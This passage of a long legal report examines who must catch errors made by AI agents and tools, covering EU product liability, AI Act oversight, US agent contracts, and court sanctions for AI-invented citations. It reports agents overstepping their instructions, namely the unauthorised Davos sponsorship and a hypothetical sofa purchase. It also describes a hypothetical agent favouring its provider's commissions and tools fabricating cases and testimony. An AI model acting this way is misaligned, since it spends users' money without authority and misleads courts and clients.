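Other courts do not have to follow the decision. In a message to colleagues titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal academic Hedley (2024) describes it as low-level and rather superficial in its analysis. Air Canada also claimed that its contract protected it but never produced the relevant clauses, so Rivers did not have to decide whether a company can make its customers do the checking. The chatbot was also describing the airline's own rules, which the airline could easily have verified. The case would therefore help a guest when a hotel's AI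 agent misquotes the hotel's prices, but it would be less useful to someone whose own agent booked the wrong month.

### Unfair terms in the UK and the EU

Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the two sides' rights and obligations, to the consumer's disadvantage. A 1993 EU directive sets almost the same test for terms the consumer could not negotiate. The rest of the contract usually stays in force, so a user in Dublin could keep using an agent after a court struck down the provider's limit on liability.

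Some exclusions fail without any such test. A company cannot exclude its liability to a British consumer for death or injury caused by its negligence. A company that provides a service must use reasonable care and skill. It cannot remove that duty by contract or limit its liability to less than the price the consumer paid. These rules help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic have separate terms for Europe.

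Whether a duty to check is unfair probably depends on how realistic it is. A clause requiring users to read the emails their agent drafts would be easy to defend, but one requiring them to confirm every action independently is more open to challenge if the agent takes 200 actions a month without asking. The provider could reply that users can turn on approvals. It could also argue that user supervision is part of the contract's main subject matter, which courts do not assess for fairness if the wording is clear.

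If a user wins this argument and the court disregards the clause that makes users responsible, the provider does not automatically have to do the checking. It still has only its general duties, such as reasonable care, and a judge would have to decide whether those include looking for duplicate invoices.

American law has no equivalent general test of fairness. Courts can refuse to enforce an "unconscionable" term, which usually means one that is extremely one-sided and that the customer had no real choice about. Unconscionability is harder to prove than a significant imbalance.

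### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) overrides a provider's terms completely, but only for certain kinds of harm. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law that left unclear whether software was a product. Software is now a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud, and the manufacturer is the company that developed the system or sells it under its own brand. If a defect causes harm that the directive covers, the manufacturer must pay even if it was careful, and no contract can exclude or limit what it owes the injured person.

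OpenAI opened dots to personal subscribers in the EU shortly before the new rules begin, so the 1985 law may still apply to dots until an update changes them substantially.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the company presented the product, how people could be expected to use it, and whether it can keep learning after release. But a defect leads to compensation only if it causes injury, damages property, or destroys or corrupts data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm.

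| What the agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Turns off the heating during a frost, and a pipe bursts and floods the house | Yes, if a defect caused it | Property damage |
| Deletes 15 years of family photographs | Yes, unless the family can restore them for free | Loss of private data |
| Deletes a firm's customer database | No | Only people can claim, and not for data used for professional purposes |
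| Pays the plumber twice | No | Purely financial loss |
| Books a hotel for July instead of June | No | Purely financial loss |
| Tells a babysitter that the family needs them when it does not | No | Purely financial loss |

A household agent's most likely errors mostly fall in the last three rows. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) draws the same distinction for business, noting that JPMorgan leaves the losses from an AI agent with the customer and that the directive will not change this, because it compensates harm to people rather than lost money. Victims can still use other laws, such as national rules on contracts and negligence, but a provider's limits on liability may then apply again.

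The directive gives providers a reason to look for errors, though it does not require anyone to do so. It can also reduce the compensation of users who neglect their own checks. Suppose the householder ignores an alert that the heating is off, and the burst pipe ruins the flat below as well. A court could reduce the householder's compensation because they were partly at fault, but not the neighbour's, because a third party's carelessness does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim.

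Victims must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult when the evidence is on the provider's servers. Courts can therefore order the provider to disclose it, and must presume a defect if the provider refuses. They must also presume one after an obvious malfunction in normal use. If a technical case is excessively difficult to prove, showing that a defect is likely can be enough. The provider may challenge any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

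When a start-up builds an agent on another company's model and the model is defective, each company can be liable for the full amount of the damages. The victim does not have to work out which of them should have found the defect.

The European Commission proposed and later withdrew a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault in developing or using an AI system had caused harm. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for trying again. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers disagree, and quotes one Green member as saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". Product liability already covers exploding chargers, so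 the comparison is a weaker argument for new rules on wrong payments.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to assigning the duty to catch errors, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* applies to providers, and its *Article 26* applies to deployers.

Suppose a company uses an agent to screen job applications. Under Article 14, the provider must design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The person overseeing it must be able to:

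- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse a decision
- stop it safely.

The provider can build these measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to take. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

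Under Article 26, the company must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the agent and keep its logs for at least six months. If the company has reason to think the agent presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend its use of the agent and inform the provider and the regulator. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk AI system.

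OpenAI's terms also require users to oversee their dots, but do not promise them the training or information to do it well. The Act pairs the duty with the means to perform it by requiring the provider to supply the controls and the deployer to supply a capable person with enough authority to use them. It does not limit how many applications one person may oversee, so a recruiter could have all the right controls and too little time. The "support" required by Article 26 might be read to include time, but the article does not mention it.

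Most household agents are outside these rules. The main high-risk list covers areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The definition of a deployer in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* also excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. A parent using a dot therefore has no duties under Article 26, and nobody else has to oversee the dot on the parent's behalf.

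The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, adding human oversight does not take a system out of the high-risk category, because the Act requires oversight of all systems in that category. A recruitment company could not avoid the high-risk rules by putting an approval button on every rejection. However, a system's classification depends on the purpose its provider intends, so the provider of a general agent may be able to stay outside the rules by stating that the agent is not for recruitment. Carmakers can use their stated intentions in a similar way under the driving levels.

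None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the main list, such as the recruitment agent, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

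Once the rules apply, they may also help people who sue. Under the product liability directive, courts must presume a product is defective if it does not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred. If a high-risk agent injured someone and had no working stop control, the victim could point to Article 14 instead of having to explain what went wrong inside the model.

### Contracts made by agents in the United States

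American law has allowed software to make contracts for more than 20 years. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew what the programs were doing. A user therefore can't cancel a hotel booking their agent made just because they never read it.

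Cases in which an agent exceeds its instructions are harder. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also recognises contracts made by electronic agents, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but it does not define when that is so. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to find him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. The organisers could argue that he had sent the agent to negotiate, and he could argue that he had never authorised it to buy a sponsorship.

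The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act's rule on mistakes was written for people dealing with machines. Someone who types the wrong date into a hotel's automated booking system may be able to cancel if the system gave them no chance to correct the date and they report the mistake promptly. If the user's agent enters the wrong date, it is unclear whether this counts as the user's mistake. Many booking sites also show a summary before payment, which gives the agent a chance to correct the date even if the user never sees the page.

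California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. This rules out an argument like Air Canada's, and it applies to a family using an agent as well as to the company that built it. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm or that someone else was also at fault. As Yao points out, the law does not determine how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer.

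### Payments and consumer protection

When an agent spends money wrongly, American payment law may help the user more than the provider's terms do. How much it helps depends on the error and on how the agent paid.

If the agent paid the plumber's second invoice by credit card, the householder could dispute it as a charge for work the plumber never did, and the card company would have to investigate. For payments from a bank account, the law mainly protects customers against payments they did not authorise and mistakes by the bank. If the agent paid that way, the bank would probably owe the householder nothing, because it made the payment exactly as instructed.

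The sofa case is less certain. The householder asked only for the price, so they never authorised the purchase. But under the federal rules for bank payments, if a customer gives another person access to the account, that person's payments generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. This prevents customers from lending someone a card and then disputing what that person spends. The rules were written with people in mind, and it is unclear whether giving an AI agent access has the same effect. For credit cards, a court would ask whether the agent appeared to have authority, and a shop that received valid card details could argue that it did.

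These protections also rely on the customer to check for errors. For both cards and bank accounts, the customer generally has 60 days from the relevant statement to report an error. A householder who never reads the statements may lose the right to a correction, even though they bought the agent to avoid dealing with bills.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices whatever customers have agreed to. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, a company that advertised its AI service as a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled without a court ruling on the accusation, agreeing to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. If an agent's provider advertised automatic checks that it did not carry out, the FTC could act even if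 the terms made users responsible for errors.

### Tool, employee or product?

Where no statute settles the matter, courts will probably compare AI agents with something they already know. Which comparison they choose affects who has to catch an error and who pays for it.

| The agent is like | Who has to catch its errors | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | The user, at every step | The user if they were careless, or the maker if the tool was defective |
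| An employee | The user, as the employer | The user, for mistakes made in the course of the job |
| An independent contractor | Mostly the contractor | The contractor, unless the user chose or approved the harmful method |
| A product | The provider, through design, testing and warnings | The provider, for the kinds of harm that product law covers |

Comparing an AI system to a tool works when the system drafts an email and waits for the user. The comparison fits less well when the system chooses its own steps, because the user cannot check steps they don't see.

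Treating the agent as an employee is harsher on users than it may appear. An employer usually has to pay for an employee's mistakes at work, even after supervising the employee carefully. But employees can also be sued or dismissed, which gives them reasons to take care that software lacks. An AI agent also doesn't meet the usual legal definition of an agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the leading American statement of the law, which requires one person to ask another to act for them and the other to consent. Kolt still finds the comparison useful for identifying problems, such as an agent knowing more than the person it works for. He doubts that monitoring, the usual solution, will work for agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions are hard to interpret.

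Yao prefers to compare many agents to independent contractors. A customer who hires a builder chooses the result and leaves the method to the builder, so the customer is generally not liable for a careless method. Heyneman similarly chose the goal of speaking at Davos, and the agent chose the sponsorship. Since software can't pay compensation, Yao would hold liable the company that let the agent make such commitments without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. This goes beyond the contractor rule, because the company that sold the builder's tools is not normally liable in the builder's place.

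Yao compares an agent that abandons the user's goal altogether to an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for leaving one's work to pursue personal business. The employer is not normally liable for what happens on a frolic. When an agent does this, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective product.

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that agents mostly resemble traditional products and need adjustments to existing law rather than a new system. For example, Herbosch would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. American manufacturers are liable for such defects even if they were careful, so a victim would not have to prove that the developer was negligent. But American product liability, like the European directive, generally excludes purely financial losses, so treating the agent as a product would do little to help someone who lost only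 the price of a non-refundable hotel room.

Product law may also fail to cover an agent that works properly but serves someone other than the user. ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026) argues that a product can be safe and do exactly what its maker intended while putting the maker's profit before the user's interests. Suppose an agent always books the more expensive of two suitable hotels because its provider earns a commission. Financial advisers and lawyers owe their clients a duty of loyalty that forbids this. Software developers ordinarily owe users no such duty, and users would struggle to notice the problem because every booking looks correct.

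Yao proposes that courts use the agent's logs to classify each harmful step separately, rather than choose one comparison for the whole product. The court would ask whether the user had set a goal, and whether the step served that goal, was within the agent's permissions, and was risky enough to require confirmation. Paying the plumber's second invoice served the householder's goal of getting the bills paid, so it was not a frolic. Buying the sofa did not help the agent find out the sofa's price, so the developer would be responsible under Yao's approach.

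This approach depends on complete logs, which the provider usually controls. Yao would therefore require the company that controls the logs to keep tamper-evident records of instructions, approvals and actions, and would let courts draw conclusions against that company if any records were missing.

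## What must lawyers check?

Professional and court rules require lawyers to look up the cases they cite, whatever the terms of the software they use. Their clients do not have to. This is the arrangement in which a professional vouches for the result. It is unusually well documented because judges often publish their reasons when lawyers fail to check.

In American federal courts, a lawyer must sign every filing made for a client. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whoever presents a document certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments have a basis in law and its factual claims are supported by evidence or probably will be. The certification covers the whole document, so the lawyer is responsible for a false sentence whether it came from a trainee, a textbook or ChatGPT.

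Lawyers must still check citations when a better tool makes fewer errors. Suppose a tool invents only one citation in 200. If its errors are independent of each other, about one in ten briefs with 20 citations will contain at least one invented citation, and nobody can tell which briefs without checking. A judge can fine a lawyer for failing to check, or remove them from the case, but cannot do either to software.

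### Opinion 512 and the newer rules

The American Bar Association (ABA), the main national body for American lawyers, published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. This advisory opinion applies the ABA's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the states have adopted in varying forms as binding rules.

The rule on competence requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, and to verify its output. How much they verify depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise hundreds of contracts may not have to read them all if they have tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. A tool designed for legal work may also need less checking than a general one. A tool's capability affects how much lawyers have to check, but they remain responsible for judging how much is enough.

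The duty of candour requires lawyers to be honest with the court. Before filing AI-assisted work, they must review its analysis as well as its citations. They must correct misleading arguments, misstatements of law or fact, and any failure to mention controlling authority (decisions the court must follow). The rules on supervision require managers to set clear AI policies, and supervisors to train their staff and make sure they comply.

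The rule on fees affects who pays for the checking. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for time spent. If they instruct the tool for 15 minutes and check its draft for an hour, the client pays for an hour and a quarter, however long drafting used to take. Under a fixed fee, time spent checking reduces the lawyer's profit, which gives them a reason to skimp on it.

Some newer rules are more specific. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in May the Florida Supreme Court began requiring filings to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". California's SB 574, in the version the state Senate passed in January 2026, would forbid citing anything that the responsible lawyer has not personally read and verified. Software could do much of the checking Florida requires, but it couldn't replace the lawyer's own reading under the California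 bill.

Clio, which sells software to law firms, doubts that lawyers need new rules. Its *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* argues that lawyers have always had a duty to supervise work produced in their name, including work by typists and junior colleagues.

These rules concern the lawyer and the filing, so they also apply when an AI agent does the work. If a lawyer gave an agent a court login and had it research, write and file a motion overnight, the lawyer would have vouched for the motion before reading it, because filing a motion certifies it. A lawyer can let an agent research and draft unattended, but needs to check the result before the agent files it.

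### The leading cases

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's claim against an airline in New York, made the problem famous. One of the passenger's lawyers did his research with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed the filing. When neither the airline's lawyers nor the court could find several of the cases it cited, Judge Kevin Castel ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce them. The lawyer who had done the research asked ChatGPT for the missing cases instead of looking them up. Castel described the legal analysis in ChatGPT's answer as "gibberish". According to LeanLaw, ChatGPT had made up six cases, and the penalty was $5,000. Castel accepted lawyers' use of reliable AI tools but held that they must make sure their filings are accurate.

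In the leading English decision, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court said that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. They have the same duty if they rely on research that someone else did with AI.

Frederick Ayinde challenged his local council's failure to provide him with temporary housing. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that did not exist. When the council's solicitor pointed this out, the barrister drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered her and the law centre that had hired her to pay the council £2,000 each.

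She denied using AI. The High Court considered that she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI, in which case her denial was untrue. Either would be contempt of court. The court referred her to her regulator but decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and questions about her training and supervision remained unanswered.

The court also considered an £89.4 million claim against a Qatari bank. The claimant had researched the law himself, partly with AI, and his solicitor submitted the results to the court without checking them. Eighteen of the 45 citations were to cases that did not exist. One of the invented decisions was attributed to the judge who was reading the papers. The solicitor reported himself to his regulator, and the court also referred him.

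American judges had mostly responded to false citations with reprimands and modest fines. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama deliberately broke with that practice in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025). Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, was suing Alabama's former prisons commissioner, whose lawyers came from the firm Butler Snow. A partner there used ChatGPT to find support for two routine motions and added five false citations without checking them. Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

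Butler Snow pointed out that real cases supported the same legal points. Manasco called this "a stroke of pure luck" and refused to reduce the penalty, because a lighter one would encourage lawyers who already felt sure of the law to skip the checking. She also found a gap in the written rules. Rule 11 does not apply to this kind of motion, and Alabama's rule on candour forbids only *knowingly* false statements, so it may not cover a lawyer who never checked. She relied instead on the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers who appear before it.

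EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach* questions whether such severe penalties are necessary and prefers a "calibrated approach". Manasco's answer was that small fines had plainly failed to deter people.

The most important case of 2026 is probably from New Mexico's highest court. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT invented police testimony. Earlier leading cases mostly concerned false statements about the law, which a lawyer can check in a public database. To check testimony, the lawyer has to compare the brief with the trial record. The stakes were also higher than in *Johnson*, a dispute over the date of a deposition.

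Penalties still vary widely. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but granted part of his motion. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge imposed sanctions that ended a case, then ordered the lawyer who had filed false citations to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

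That order compensated people who had done somebody else's checking. In *Mata*, *Ayinde* and *Johnson* too, the opposing side spotted the false citations. This safeguard depends on an opponent with the time and money to check, and judges are not a reliable replacement. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that AI-invented material has fooled judges as well.

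### Signing other people's work

Several lawyers often work on one filing, and each may assume that another has checked it. Manasco found that no lawyer had made sure the Butler Snow motions were free of false statements before they reached her. The table shows how courts have treated the people involved in such filings.

| Case | Person | Part in the filing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Johnson* | Partner | Added ChatGPT's citations without checking them | Reprimand, removal from the case, referral to the bar |
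| *Johnson* | Lawyer who signed and filed | Checked the partner's additions only for grammar and typing errors | The same |
| *Johnson* | Head of the practice group | Let his name appear on both motions and verified nothing | The same |
| *Johnson* | Two other named lawyers | Did not write or review the motions | No penalty |
| *Ayinde* | Solicitor | Relied on the barrister, and responded inadequately to the council's warning | Referral to his regulator |
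| *Ayinde* | Paralegal | Repeatedly asked the barrister for the cases and followed instructions | Not at fault |

The lawyer who signed the *Johnson* motions did not know that the partner, his direct supervisor, had used ChatGPT. The lawyer did not normally check citations that his supervisors added. Manasco still held him responsible, because anyone who signs a motion has to make sure it is true. At a hearing two months before her ruling, Butler Snow had told her that the firm needed to make clear to junior lawyers that they must verify whatever they sign, even if it comes from someone senior. A junior lawyer may find it awkward to check a supervisor's work, but can point to the rule.

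Courts are sometimes more lenient with a person who had a duty but little time to perform it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware ruling from November 2026 that three lawyers had broken the conduct rules. The judge fined two of them $3,000 but did not fine the third, the local counsel. He had taken responsibility for the brief's errors but said he had received it at the last minute.

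Courts have treated firms more leniently than individual lawyers, and an AI policy may protect a firm from punishment even when it fails to prevent the error. Butler Snow had warned its lawyers about AI in June 2023 and required them to get permission before using it and to check the results fully. The partner ignored this policy, and Manasco released the firm without a penalty. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a similar outcome at a firm that had trained more than 200 employees in AI. The court spared the firm but ordered the lawyer who chaired its AI subcommittee to pay $2,500 himself.

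The High Court of Justice also held that managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers must take practical measures to ensure that everyone understands and follows the rules on AI. In future cases, it will ask whether they did. The law centre in *Ayinde* had never checked its barristers' citations, and now requires its staff to check all of them.

### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, runs the best-known database of court decisions involving material made up by AI. It listed 2,334 cases on 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The United States accounted for 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed on 10 October (Vaquill AI, 2026). American court records are easier to search than most, so this does not show that American lawyers are more careless.

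Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It counts decisions rather than errors, but one lawyer's filings can contain many errors. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports at least 46 false items in one Florida lawyer's filings. The database also omits errors that nobody noticed or that the court did not mention in a decision.

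Many of the people in the database are not lawyers. UNC Law Library found that in June, about 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves and 40% involved lawyers. In Britain, 64% of the entries in Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* involved people representing themselves and 18% involved lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee's list includes suspected and disputed incidents.

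Clio used an earlier version of Charlotin's count to estimate that American courts had documented one such case for every 41,000 filed since the start of 2023. This rate is a minimum because it covers only the errors that courts reported, and many of the 41,000 cases involved no legal argument. Charlotin does not consider the number large.

His quarterly totals have fallen during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the fourth quarter by late November. He mainly credits better AI models and tools. Stricter penalties may have helped too, but the two effects can't be separated using these figures. The figures also lag behind lawyers' behaviour, since the Delaware ruling in November concerned a brief from the year before. Obvious errors are the easiest to detect, so the total could fall while subtler ones become more common.

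### Does it exist, does it support the point, and what is missing?

Checking that a case exists takes a few minutes and costs little, so a qualified lawyer has hardly any excuse for failing to do it. The National Archives' database is free, and automated citation checkers can do much of the checking. In *Johnson*, Manasco thought that even a spot check would have exposed the problem. Yet Masnick reports in *ai hallucinations* that after a court caught lawyers for an American campaign group citing fake cases, they filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases.

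People without a lawyer may not know where to check the cases they cite. In a British tax case from 2023, a woman cited nine tribunal decisions that did not exist. She had never heard of the free websites where she could have searched for them.

Even good legal databases can temporarily contain fake cases. After Castel attached one of the invented *Mata* cases to his ruling, Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, added its text, with links to other fake cases. They removed the text within days and now put warnings on decisions that discuss fake cases.

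Someone has to read a case to find out whether it supports the point. The barrister in *Ayinde* later named a real case as the one she had meant to cite, but it concerned a different part of the housing law. She had also written that the law "requires" councils to provide temporary housing during a review, but the word in the law is "may". A citation checker that only checked whether the cited cases exist would have caught neither mistake.

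The lawyer in Brinsa's example had cited real cases but attributed false quotations to them. When he learned of the mistake, he removed the quotation marks and left his inaccurate account of the cases unchanged. Social Science Space analysed Charlotin's data up to December 2025 and found that invented citations were the most common type of error, but that misrepresented precedents and false quotations also appeared often.

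Finding what the AI left out is even harder. In ABA Journal's *Will generative AI ever fix its hallucination problem* (2024), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh warns that AI output may omit "key context". A lawyer could read every case in a brief and never learn that a higher court had overruled the most important one, or that a better case existed. Lawyers can catch such omissions only by repeating some of the research independently. English solicitors must tell the court about relevant cases they are aware of, but a solicitor who leaves the research to AI may be aware of fewer. Omissions are also less likely to appear in Charlotin's data, because they leave no false citation for an opponent to find.

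A competent lawyer can therefore meet the first part of the duty almost completely, and the second with enough time. For omissions, they can only make a reasonable search, and no lawyer working without AI could guarantee more.

### Error rates and the cost of checking

Specialist tools search a legal database before they answer, which should reduce invention. *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh, 2025) tested leading products in 2024 and found error rates of 17% to 33%. It counted an answer as wrong if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it, so many of the errors involved real cases. The products have changed since then, but the problem persists. UNC Law Library cites *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 federal appeals decision, as an example.

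Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a newer test, in which researchers gave several general models about 100 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025, made up 6.57% of its citations, significantly worse than earlier models in the test. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have about a 74% chance of containing at least one invented citation at that rate. Current models may do better, as Charlotin's explanation for the falling totals suggests. The 6.57% rate cannot be compared directly with Magesh's figure, which counted flawed answers rather than invented citations.

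Princeton CITP adds that newer models cite more cases per document, and less familiar cases, which can take longer to verify. A more capable model can therefore require more checking even if a smaller share of its citations is wrong.

Checking citations can take all the time an AI tool appears to save. Suppose a tool saves five hours on a motion with 20 citations, and reading each case properly takes 15 minutes. Reading all 20 takes the full five hours. A careful lawyer working without AI would also have read those cases, so much of the apparent saving came from skipping reading that the lawyer was always required to do.

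Lawyers still save time on work that is quicker to check than to do. A lawyer can correct the wording of a routine letter faster than they can write it, and can test a contract-summarising tool on a sample, as Opinion 512 allows. A tool may also find the right case sooner. Lawyers save the least time when they need to read everything in full, as with a brief that relies on many unfamiliar cases.

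### Garfield AI

One English firm has limited what its AI does so that solicitors can realistically take responsibility for its work. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority for England and Wales announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law as the first law firm to provide its services through AI. The firm's system, Garfield AI, helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims courts. It writes reminder letters, prepares court forms and guides the client through the process up to trial.

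The client must approve each step, but named solicitors are accountable for what the system produces. The client knows whether a customer has paid an invoice and can check the amount, while the solicitors know whether a letter meets the legal requirements. This matches duties to knowledge better than OpenAI's terms for dots, which make the user responsible for everything the dot does.

The regulator also barred Garfield AI from proposing case law because the regulator considers this a high-risk task for language models. As a result, nobody has to check precedents from the system. The restriction is practical because most small debt claims depend on an invoice and a contract rather than on earlier judgments.

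Garfield's prices limit how much its solicitors can check. At launch, a reminder letter cost as little as £2. If a solicitor's time cost £200 an hour, £2 would pay for 36 seconds of it. Co-founder Philip Young planned to check every document at first and only samples later. If the firm checked one letter in ten at random, it would miss about nine-tenths of the faulty ones, although it would probably notice a fault that affected hundreds of letters.

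The client is better protected against mistakes in the letters that nobody reads than a dot's user would be. English law firms must carry professional insurance, and they cannot limit their liability to clients below the minimum cover. If a business lost its £8,000 claim because of Garfield AI's mistake, it could seek the full amount from the firm, whereas OpenAI's business terms limit most claims to a year's fees or $100.

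## What must clinicians check?

Doctors, like lawyers, answer to a professional regulator for work that software helped them do. A lawyer's false citation usually reaches an opponent who has a reason to look it up, but the clinician's check is often the last one before an error harms a patient. A patient who gets the wrong dose may not know that it is wrong, and nobody can withdraw a swallowed tablet.

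### Who assigns the duty

State medical boards license American doctors and can discipline them. In 2024, their national body, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), published *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence*, which sets out what the FSMB expects of doctors who use AI. The guidance is not binding, but JD Supra points out that the FSMB represents the 71 boards that regulate these doctors.

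The boards regulate doctors, not software, so the FSMB holds the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and accountable for any harm. According to Law360, this applies even if a hospital or another employer supplied the AI.

Doctors should be able to explain why they followed an AI's recommendation. If they reject it, they should record the reason, normally that following it would have been substandard care. Even when the model is too complex for anyone to trace its steps, the doctor has to offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its answer and explain why acting on that answer was good care.

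This goes further than a duty to catch errors. A doctor who adopts correct AI advice without a reason of their own may still have fallen below the standard of care, "no matter how positive the outcome may be", whereas a householder who approves a correct payment without reading it has done no harm.

The FSMB also wants hospitals that select tools to teach doctors about them and to share reports on how well each one performs. But a medical board can discipline only doctors, so it can't discipline a hospital that does neither.

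Doctors must also review any medical records that AI creates for them. Since September 2025, Texas law (SB 1188) has allowed practitioners to use AI in diagnosis only if they review all records created with it to the state medical board's standards. They must also tell patients that they use AI.

Under California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to a patient about their health must label the message as AI-generated and explain how to reach a person. The clinic can leave out the label if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. A patient who receives an unlabelled message is therefore relying on that professional to have reviewed it properly.

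Australia's regulator of health professionals, Ahpra, takes much the same position as the FSMB. Practitioners remain responsible for safe care whatever technology they use, and those who use AI to write their notes must check that the notes are accurate. This applies even if Australia's medical device regulator has approved the tool. Ahpra also expects practitioners to know enough about a tool to use it safely, including what its maker intends it for and what its limits are.

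### The FDA's test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Whether a piece of software counts as a device depends partly on whether a clinician can check its advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors, such as heart traces.
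2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's lab results or published guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional rather than a patient.
4. It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency applies the fourth criterion. The software or its labelling should state its purpose, what information it needs, how its developers built and tested it, and which patients they tested it on. It should also point out anything missing or unusual in the individual patient's data. The FDA warns against information overload, so developers should put the facts that matter most to the decision first.

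The FDA treats software for urgent decisions as a device because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. For example, a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can fall outside the FDA's focus, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours remains a device. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the rule on urgent decisions used to be part of the third criterion, and that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical".

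The 2026 guidance is less strict about software that offers a single recommendation. Such software fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This makes sense when there is only one right antibiotic. It also makes the clinician's task more like an approval, since the clinician only has to agree to one drug instead of choosing from a list of three.

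The test concerns what the developer intends and what the clinician can review, not what the clinician does. A program that displays every study behind its advice could pass even if the doctor reads none of them. Software that passes is exempt from the FDA's device rules, so the doctor is left to do much of the checking that the regulator would otherwise have done.

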